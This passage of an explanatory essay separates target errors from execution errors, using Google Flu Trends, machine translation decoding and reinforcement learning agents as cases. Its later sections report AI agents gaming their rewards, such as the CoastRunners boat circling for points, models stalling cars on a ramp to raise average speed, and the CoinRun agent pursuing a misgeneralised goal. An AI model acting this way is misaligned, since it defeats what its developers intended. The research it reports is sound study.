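Google Flu Trends was also less accurate than a simple forecast that Lazer and colleagues built from older CDC reports and the time of year, with no search data. The simple forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.311, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a better projection of current flu than Google did. But the searches did contain useful information, because a model that combined them with the old CDC reports had an error of 0.232.

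### Overfitting, a changing search engine and changing users

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data. The 2009 method was prone to this because it chose among 50 million queries using only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). If one unrelated query in a million happened to follow the flu curve closely, the pool would contain fifty of them, more than the final model used. A query that ranks at the top of such a large pool probably does so through chance as well as relevance. This is regressional Goodhart, with past fit as the proxy for future fit.

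Requiring a query to match in all nine regions protects against local coincidences but not seasonal ones, because winter comes to all nine at about the same time. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". They say the developers weeded out seasonal terms like basketball, whereas Ginsberg and colleagues report that the cut-off at 45 excluded them automatically. Either way, removing the obviously irrelevant queries would not remove those that looked relevant but mostly followed winter.

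Some evidence suggests that the model contained such queries. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, reports that 48% of the original model's search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, or their symptoms. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC's figures closely, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short of them.

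Cook and colleagues took the good held-out results as a sign that the model was not overfitting, but they also note that every outbreak in the five years of data was an ordinary seasonal one. The held-out weeks came from one more normal winter, so a model that detected winter rather than flu would also have passed the test. Cook and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a change in how people searched. That explanation overlaps with the seasonal one, since a model that relies on winter search habits fails when flu arrives in spring.

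The later overestimates need a different explanation, and Lazer and colleagues think the most likely one is that Google changed its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches even when flu itself had not increased. The updated model was vulnerable because 69% of its search volume came from queries about flu symptoms. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the model's queries, so nobody outside the company could check which ones had drifted.

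Google's explanation was that news coverage of a severe season had made worried people search more. Lazer and colleagues reply that a scare in one winter cannot account for two years of high estimates, which is a strong point. They add that the 2009 model had coped with earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This point is weaker because the model's training data included the 2005–06 season and the first months of the pandemic, so its performance in those periods is little evidence of how it would handle a new scare.

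These changes need not have caused two years of errors. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, list three faults that kept the original model from adapting. It did not use new CDC reports as they arrived. It combined all its queries into one variable, so it could not reduce the weight of a query that had stopped being informative. It also ignored flu's seasonal pattern. Cook and colleagues had promised annual updates, but Google left the American model largely unchanged from September 2009 until the second half of 2013. Each week's error helped predict the next week's, so even a crude correction would have improved the estimates.

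Overfitting and drift both count as estimation error in the standard decomposition of excess risk, and a perfect estimate of the CDC's percentage would have had neither.

### An official figure every week

Anyone could see that the model was failing, without access to it or a separate measure of the goal, because the CDC kept publishing the number that Google was trying to predict. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, plotted the two series using data available on 26 January 2013. His chart shows a gap of 6.3 percentage points for the week ending 19 January. In February, *When Google got flu wrong*, a news article in *Nature*, reported that Google's estimate of the Christmas peak was almost double the CDC's.

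Still, the estimates had been running high for well over a year before the problem became widely known, and the usual measure of accuracy, correlation, made the error harder to notice. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that are always double the true values correlate perfectly with them. In the 2012–13 season, Google's national estimates explained 90% of the weekly variation in the CDC's figures (R² = 0.90) but overstated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.68. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how large it is in total.

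### Better models for the same target

ARGO, Yang and colleagues' model, predicts the same CDC percentage. It combines past CDC reports with individual search queries, each with its own weight. A penalty on the weights removes most of the queries, and in an average week it left 14 of the 100 candidates. The model is refitted every week to the previous two years of data, so a query that stops tracking flu loses its influence.

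Yang and colleagues ran ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it CDC reports only up to the previous week. The table shows each method's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that penalises large misses heavily, divided by the error from repeating last week's CDC figure. The middle row is a model that uses only the three most recent CDC figures.

| Method | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | Whole period |
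|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.11 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.22 |
| Recent CDC figures only | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| ARGO | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

In 2012–13, the error of Google Flu Trends was more than four times the error from simply repeating the previous week's number. ARGO beat that simple method in every season, and its advantage over the middle row shows that search data help when the model can keep adjusting how it uses them. The surge of searches in 2012–13 also affected ARGO, but it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four for Google. These are retrospective results from ARGO's own designers, who already knew which problems they had to solve. However, when they repeated the test using the CDC figures as first published, before later corrections, the accuracy hardly changed.

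Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged the service too harshly. The CDC revises its figures as late reports come in, so officials making decisions at the time also had to work with imperfect numbers. Measured against the final figures, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first estimates, excluding 2012–13. This comparison makes the service look less bad, but the CDC's first estimates were still more accurate, and in 2012–13 Google's error was 33 times as large as theirs.

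Kandula and Shaman's repair of Google Flu Trends is more persuasive than their defence of it. They trained a second model to correct Google's estimate using the previous weeks' estimates and CDC figures. Outside 2012–13, this reduced the mean squared error by 44%, to below that of a forecast from CDC data alone. In 2012–13 it reduced the error from 5.753 to 0.617, but the forecast from CDC data alone had a lower error of 0.431. They also report that their search-based estimates had no large errors in the unusually large outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

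Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) extended ARGO in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*. They combined national and regional searches and reduced the error by 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. A later version, in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, groups related searches. All of this work improved the predictions without replacing the target.

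### Influenza-like illness and confirmed influenza

The CDC's percentage is itself a proxy for influenza, since many viruses cause a fever and a cough. In studies that tested people with influenza-like illness during flu season, the share who had influenza ranged from 20% to 70%. So Google Flu Trends had some target error too.

*Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared the CDC's figures for influenza-like illness and Google's estimates with the share of laboratory tests that were positive for influenza from 2003 to 2008. The correlation with the laboratory results was 0.85 for the CDC's figures and 0.72 for Google's estimates. A perfect prediction of the target would therefore have reached 0.85. Roughly, the drop from 1 to 0.85 comes from the target and the drop from 0.85 to 0.72 comes from execution, although differences in correlation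 can't strictly be added together as losses. The second drop is concentrated in a few weeks, mostly in late 2003, when flu came early and attracted heavy news coverage. After Ortiz and colleagues removed the most influential weeks from each comparison, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.82.

Google's estimates followed laboratory-confirmed influenza less closely than the CDC's percentage did. This comparison doesn't support the idea that the high estimates of 2011–13 reflected real flu in people who never saw a doctor, but it ends in 2008, so it can't rule that out either. Kandula and Shaman point out that nobody knows how the severity of an infection affects the chance that a person searches for it.

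The target probably tracks infections worst early in a pandemic. People with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of swine flu, which would have raised the percentage even if infections had stayed the same. This is a defect for a health department estimating infections. It matters much less to a clinic planning its staffing, because patients with a fever and a cough need to be seen whichever virus they have.

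## Machine translation, where better search produced worse translations

Unlike Google Flu Trends, which had one official figure to match each week, a translation program has no single right answer, so it scores possible translations and searches for the one with the highest score. If the result is bad, either the search missed a translation with a higher score or the score is a poor guide to quality. A developer who knows of a better translation can tell which by checking whether it scores higher than the program's output.

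### The Optimization Verification test

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) explains the test with a speech recogniser. The program scores a sentence by estimating the probability that the speaker said it, given the audio clip. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^N possible sentences of N words, far too many to score one by one, so the program runs an approximate search and outputs the highest-scoring sentence it finds.

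Suppose the speaker said "I love machine learning" and the program outputs "I love robots". The developer computes the target score M for both the correct sentence, y, and the program's output, s. If M(y) > M(s), the search is at fault, because it missed a higher-scoring sentence. If M(y) ≤ M(s), the target is at fault, and more searching would not make the program choose y over s.

One sentence is little evidence about a whole system, so Ng repeats the comparison for every error in a development set, the examples that developers set aside for tuning. If 95% of the errors come from the score and 5% from the search, even a perfect search would eliminate only about 5% of them.

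The test requires a score that the developer can compute for any output, and an output better than the system's own. The better output need not be the best possible one, but the developer must identify it without using the score, because the test is meant to check the score. Ng's example is a computer-controlled helicopter that lands more roughly than a human pilot. The pilot's landing is not perfect, but if the reward function rates it above the computer's, the learning algorithm is at fault.

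In an earlier Stanford lecture, *MachineLearning-Lecture11*, Ng applies the same comparison to training. One spam filter blocks 2% of legitimate email. Another lets more spam through but blocks only 0.01% of legitimate email, and users prefer it. The developer can score the second filter's weights on the first filter's training objective. If they score higher than the first filter's own weights, the first filter's training has not converged, and if they don't, the objective is wrong. Ng says people very often keep working on the optimiser when the problem is the objective.

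The test compares only two outputs. When the better output has the higher score, the search has failed, but a better search will not necessarily improve the results, because a third output, worse than both, may score higher still.

### Beam search and exact search

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports such a case in neural machine translation. The model writes a translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a marker that ends the sentence. The log probability of a whole translation is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the source sentence and the tokens before it. The usual aim is to output the translation with the highest log probability.

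With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 tokens or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. Beam search avoids examining them all by keeping only a fixed number of candidates, called the beam width. It starts with an empty translation, extends each unfinished candidate by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. It stops when the most probable candidate ends with the end marker. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step.

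Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search to find the most probable translation. The search begins with the log probability of the beam search output as its bound. It then extends one partial translation as far as it can before going back to try another, and abandons any partial translation whose log probability falls below the bound.

This pruning is safe because every token has a probability below one, so its logarithm is negative and each added token lowers the total. If beam search found a complete translation at −10 and a partial translation has already fallen to −10.5, no continuation can bring it back to −10. The search raises the bound whenever it finds a complete translation that beats it. It also tries the end marker first at every step, which often raises the bound early and saves work. The method is too slow for practical translation, but it is guaranteed to find the highest score.

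In their terms, a search error occurs when the program fails to find the translation with the highest score, and a model error occurs when the model gives the highest score to a bad translation.

### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German with the same model and three kinds of search.

| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | Length ratio | BLEU |
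|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. It is itself a proxy for quality, and sometimes a poor one. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which a human translation had a lower BLEU score than a machine translation, although professional translators gave the human translation less than a fifth as many error points. But the fall in BLEU from 30.3 to 2.1 reflects a real loss of quality, because for more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words at all.

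Other types of model had the same problem. Even the best of the four models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of the sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the main model scored the empty translation highest for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

An example with invented numbers shows how an empty translation can score higher than a good one. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. The probability of the whole translation is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation scores higher, even though its probability is also very low.

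The results fit the identity for splitting a loss from the first section. BLEU applies to a whole test set, so an option here is a complete set of 2,169 translations. Let G be its BLEU score, as a rough stand-in for quality, and M its total log probability. Then m is the output of exact search and s is the output of beam search, and the second bracket is

G(m) − G(s) = 2.1 − 30.3 = −28.2.

The target error is 28.2 BLEU points larger than the actual loss with beam search, whatever score the best possible translations would get.

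Beam search avoided the empty translation because it discards candidates early. At the first step, it ranks the end marker against every possible first word. If ten words are more probable than the end marker, a beam of width 10 drops the empty translation. The surviving candidates lose probability with each added token and may end up far less probable than the empty translation, but by then beam search can no longer return it.

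Developers who looked only at the output of ordinary beam search would therefore have seen a reasonable system with no empty translations. Moving from greedy search to a beam of width 10 raised BLEU by a point and reduced search errors, as one would expect with a good target. But widening the beam to 100 took ten times the computing time, reduced search errors only to 53.6%, and lowered BLEU because the translations became too short. Other researchers had already noticed that wide beams hurt quality. Stahlberg and Byrne showed how far the decline would go, and concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

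Ng's test gives the right diagnosis if the developer applies it to the output of exact search. The beam search translation is better than the blank output but has a lower score, so the target is at fault. If the developer instead compared greedy output with a better translation from beam search, they would often conclude, also correctly, that the search was at fault. But a developer who kept improving the search would eventually ruin the translations.

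### Dividing the score by length

A common fix, length normalisation, divides a translation's log probability by its length, so that long translations no longer lose because they have more tokens. This changes the target but does not change the search. It also makes the simple pruning rule unsafe, because an extra token can raise the average log probability. Stahlberg and Byrne dealt with this by keeping a separate bound for each length. This slowed the search, and they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, so they completed only 48.3% of the test set. The completed sentences seem to have been easier, since ordinary beam search scored 37.0 BLEU on them.

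| Search | BLEU without normalisation | BLEU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

On these sentences, exact search without normalisation scored 9.8 points below beam search with a width of 10. Normalisation recovered 9.2 of those points, and with it, more thorough search no longer did harm. But exact search with normalisation still scored 0.6 points below ordinary beam search, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the underlying model.

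A difference of 0.6 points on less than half of the test set is weak support for that conclusion, but their other evidence is better. When they barred translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search still produced a cluster of outputs at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. The bias therefore favours short translations in general, and barring empty ones does not remove it. They also object that length normalisation has no justification in probability theory and often has to be retuned when the beam width changes.

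In another experiment, they forced exact search to produce a translation of the same length as the beam search output, and both scored 37.0 BLEU. The remaining search errors therefore made no difference to BLEU among translations of that length. When they used the length of the human reference instead, exact search scored 37.9.

### Whether to blame the model or the decision rule

Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the empty translations to the model's massive failure to account for adequacy, meaning how well a translation conveys the content of the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, mainly blame the decision to output the single most probable translation. This rule is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, and beam search approximates it.

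Eikema and Aziz drew random translations from the model, choosing each token according to the model's own probabilities, instead of searching for the highest-scoring translation. They drew 1,000 translations of each source sentence, using German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. The empty translation appeared for between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair, and then only about once in the 1,000 samples. The model spread its probability so thinly that for 46.7% of the English–German test sentences, all 1,000 samples differed. The random translations also usually resembled human ones more closely than the beam search output did in length, vocabulary and word order.

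Even a perfect model can score a bad translation highest under these conditions. Suppose human translators mistakenly leave a certain sentence blank once in 10,000 times, and otherwise choose evenly among 100,000 good wordings. Each good wording then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so the blank is about ten times as probable as any of them. A model that reproduced the translators' behaviour exactly would therefore score the blank highest.

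Eikema and Aziz note that seeking the most probable output makes sense only if a translation is worth 1 when it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. They propose minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead, which samples translations from the model and outputs the one with the highest average similarity to the others. An empty translation scores poorly because it resembles nothing else in the set.

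Their own results for MBR are mixed. With 30 samples per sentence, it averaged 28.8 on the test sets on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, against 28.6 for beam search. It did better than beam search when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala, but worse in the other four directions. From English to German, for example, it scored 31.5 against 34.9 for beam search. MBR also used METEOR to choose its outputs, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. The results show that the model contains useful information beyond its top choice, but not that this way of using it is generally better.

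The disagreement is partly about which step is being examined. In training, the target is the probability the model gives to the human translations in its data. In decoding, when the trained model translates a new sentence, the target is the probability the model gives to its output. The perfect model of the careless translators has no execution error in training, but its probabilities are a bad target for decoding. If the translators never left anything blank, a model that gave the blank a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have made an execution error in training, which would become a target error in decoding.

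Moving one ten-thousandth of the probability from good translations to the empty translation lowers the log probability of each good translation by only 0.0001, so the training score hardly changes. This makes the decoding target hard to fix through training alone, although better models do help. Stahlberg and Byrne's strongest model gave its highest score to the empty translation about half as often as their main model did.

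When the score is at fault, Ng advises improving how the program learns or computes it. Eikema and Aziz show that a developer can also keep the learned probabilities and change what the program maximises. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) takes a middle position. It accepts that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution, but investigates why the most probable outputs are sometimes bad and whether methods that search for probable outputs can still be useful.

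### Choosing translations by automatic quality metrics

A model's probabilities can also mislead for reasons other than length. Freitag and colleagues cite a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", with a log probability of −2.82. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", but the model gave their sentences lower log probabilities, −18.1 and −18.74, so by Ng's test the target is at fault here too.

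Freitag and colleagues replaced the target by using MBR decoding with 1,000 samples per sentence. They measured similarity with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human judgements of translations. Professional translators then marked the errors, with one point for most minor errors and five for each major error.

| English–German translation | BLEU | Model's log probability | Error points per segment |
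|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.661 |

Both BLEURT versions produced significantly better translations than beam search, even though their translations had lower model probability and lower BLEU scores. A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the improvement.

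Other metrics were worse targets. Freitag and colleagues also chose translations from the same samples with COMET-QE, which estimates quality from the source and the translation, without a reference. The translations selected with its 2021 version scored 12.8 on that metric, compared with 10.9 for beam search and 11.4 for a human translation. But professional translators, rating from 0 to 6, gave the selected translations 3.44 and the beam search output 4.47. Some of the selected translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR is less prone to this because a nonsensical sample rarely resembles the others. But MBR with BLEURT also failed when the samples came from a smaller model. The BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5, while the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

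By 2024, even the gains from a good model were in doubt. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with various neural metrics. Human raters judged translations of 400 source texts in each of six language pairs. Selecting by a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding, and in several cases it was significantly worse.

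Checking the results with a different metric did not reveal the problem. Six other neural metrics scored the translations selected using MetricX-QE higher than greedy output, but raters judged them worse. In one Chinese example, a seller says that an order has not been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent translation that says the seller does not have the item in stock.

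Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came from better fluency and style, which modern language models already have, so that the metrics' weakness on accuracy now matters more. MBR with a metric such as MetricX compares the samples only with one another and ignores the source. This protects against rare nonsense, but a fluent mistake that many samples share can still be chosen.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in greedy output, and the method was the best in five of the six language pairs. This is probably because metrics have different faults, so a bad translation that scores well on one often scores badly on others. The study used only one translation model and one rater per translation, so the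 size of the benefit is uncertain.

The organisers of the annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation faced the same problem in 2025. In August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that its automatic rankings might favour systems that choose among candidates by MBR or quality estimation, and said that human evaluation would replace them. In November, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reported that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably below the best systems. It was still the strongest entry in the competition's restricted category. The drop fits the August warning, but a change in rank cannot show how much of the automatic lead came from selecting translations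 by metric.

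## Two game-playing agents, one with a wrong reward and one with a right reward

A video game can calculate the reward for any sequence of moves, so a developer can score an agent's play and a better player's on the same scale. This makes it easy to apply Ng's test of whether the target ranks a known better output above the system's own. The test gives opposite results for a boat in a racing game and a character that had to fetch a coin, although both agents looked skilled.

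### A racing boat that did not race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

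The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to reach each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI also reports that the circling scored more than anyone can score by completing the course normally. The highest-scoring way to play is therefore not a normal race, and more training would not have sent the boat to the finish line. The boat's lead over human players is not enough to show this, because it might only mean that those players were bad at hitting targets.

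DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which here would mean giving every position a fixed value, such as its distance along the course. The boat would gain points when it moved to a position with a higher value and lose them when it moved back, so a full circle would earn nothing overall. In the actual game, the boat gained points for every hit and lost none for turning back, so it earned more with every circle.

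OpenAI suggested several fixes, all of which change the target. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its behaviour, and OpenAI thought that very little of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong. An agent might learn from ordinary racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and then drive off the road where the stakes are much higher.

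### A character that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they have not trained on. A character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and hitting an obstacle kills the character. The game generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

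In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing. The agents learned to reach the end of these levels competently. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each test level. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

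An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so the share of coins it collects is a poor guide to what it is pursuing. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It reports that the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

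Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

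Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and using more such levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was also enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But small amounts of variety do not always work this well. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using the location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

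An agent that has learned the wrong goal differs from one that has simply lost its skills, and Langosco and colleagues define the difference formally. Let τ be a record of the agent's behaviour in the new environment. They compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

p_agt is the probability of the behaviour if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards. p_dev is its probability if it comes from a fixed rule d that pursues nothing, averaged over possible rules. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward but p_agt is on average higher than p_dev.

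In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that reliably headed for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments, so in CoinRun the diagnosis depends on watching what the agent does.

### Opposite results from the Optimization Verification test

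In the boat game, a human player's finished race is better than the agent's circling but earns fewer points, so the target is at fault. For the coin agent, fetching a coin from the middle of a level is better than running past it. Fetching the coin earns 10 points and running past it earns none, so the target is sound and the fault lies in execution. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction between a misspecified reward and goal misgeneralisation.

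The coin agent already did well on its training levels, so more training on them would probably not have helped. Its loss is estimation error, and it needed to train on different levels.

Making the agent more skilful would not have fixed the problem either, and in a riskier setting it could do harm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could worsen outcomes, because the agent would use those skills to pursue the wrong goal.

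### What happens as agents become more capable

The boat is one agent in one game, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied wrong rewards more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing. For each proxy, they also defined a "true" reward to represent the goal. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on both rewards, mainly varying model size.

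| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
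| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small models slowed the highway traffic slightly and merged. Larger models stopped their own cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But average commuting time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

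Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. The small models' behaviour gave little warning of these changes, so a developer who tested only small models would have had little reason to distrust the reward.

The proxies were not obviously bad, since most still correlated positively with the true reward in trained agents, though the correlation was lower than early in training. Only the proxy that used average speed in the merging simulation had a negative correlation. More training could also turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one. The results summary lists the Riverraid proxy for movement as harmless, but elsewhere the paper reports that longer training under such a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

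Whether the proxy reward in the insulin example is wrong depends on what the patient wants. Larger models reduced patients' risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so treatment becomes more expensive overall if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. Their true reward assumes a patient who wants the lowest expected cost. For a patient who cares only about risk, the larger models' treatment is better and the proxy is not wrong.

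Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often wrong rewards cause harm in practice. The study shows that failures like the boat's also happen outside that one game, and that an agent can get worse at its intended task while earning more of the reward it was given.

They also tested whether a developer could catch the problem without knowing the true reward, by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted, moderately good agent. Each of their simple detectors did poorly on at least one of five tasks, where it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%).

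### Whether the coin agent also had a wrong target

According to Maier and colleagues, a limited model or an imperfect training algorithm leaves the objective unchanged, but limited data changes the objective the system trains on. On this view, the coin agent's target was the average reward over its training levels, where running to the end and fetching the coin each earned 10 points. Under Ng's test, the target is at fault unless the better output scores strictly higher. The two scores tie on these levels, so the test puts the fault in the coin agent's target, as it does for the boat.

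The disagreement is about what "target" means. If it means the game's scoring rule, which gives 10 points for a coin wherever it is placed, the target was right and the training levels were too uniform. If it means the average score over those training levels, the target was wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. The scoring rule preserves that ranking in every level, but the training average does not, because it gives the same score to two policies that the developers would rank differently.

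The scoring rule is the more useful choice because it distinguishes between two repairs. Moving a few coins would have broken the tie between the two policies, but raising the coin's value from 10 to 100 points would not have, because both collected every coin in training.

Even then, the agent has little incentive to pursue the coin. If 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per level on average. That was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, but it might not be if such levels were rarer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows, in theory and in experiments, that training an agent to maximise its average reward on a fixed mix of levels can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

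The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Running past a reachable coin has a regret of 10 points, no matter how rare such levels are. The experiments were promising, but the paper reports that current versions of the method do not prevent the failure in every case.

Sometimes even the training reward doesn't settle which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so the reward never distinguished colour from shape. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In runs where the red line didn't block its way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

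### Turner's objection to the division

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to dividing alignment into an outer problem, writing an objective that fully captures what people want, and an inner problem, training an AI to care only about that objective. He calls the first part "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A very capable agent that cares about high grades has a reason to look for mistakes in the grading, so the grader would have to be nearly perfect.

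Turner sees a reward as a tool for shaping an agent's behaviour and thinks it need not describe the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is useful even though lifting the paws is not the trainer's goal. Turner also argues that people acquired their values through the brain's reward system without coming to value the reward itself, so he thinks an AI need not care about its training objective either.

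The experiments partly support him. The coin reward described the goal correctly, but the agent still learned the wrong goal, so a correct reward is not enough to ensure good behavior. It is not always necessary either, since some of Pan and colleagues' smaller models behaved acceptably under wrong rewards.

But a developer can accept all this and still use the division to diagnose a failure. Turner mainly criticizes a plan for building AI, and he grants that thinking in terms of outer and inner alignment has some uses. The division is useful if it helps the developer decide what to fix. Training the boat on a hundred more courses with the same scoring and reappearing targets would still reward circling, so the developer should change the scoring. Rewriting the coin reward would achieve nothing, so the developer should change the levels. A developer who knew only that training had shaped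 the wrong behaviour would not know which to try.

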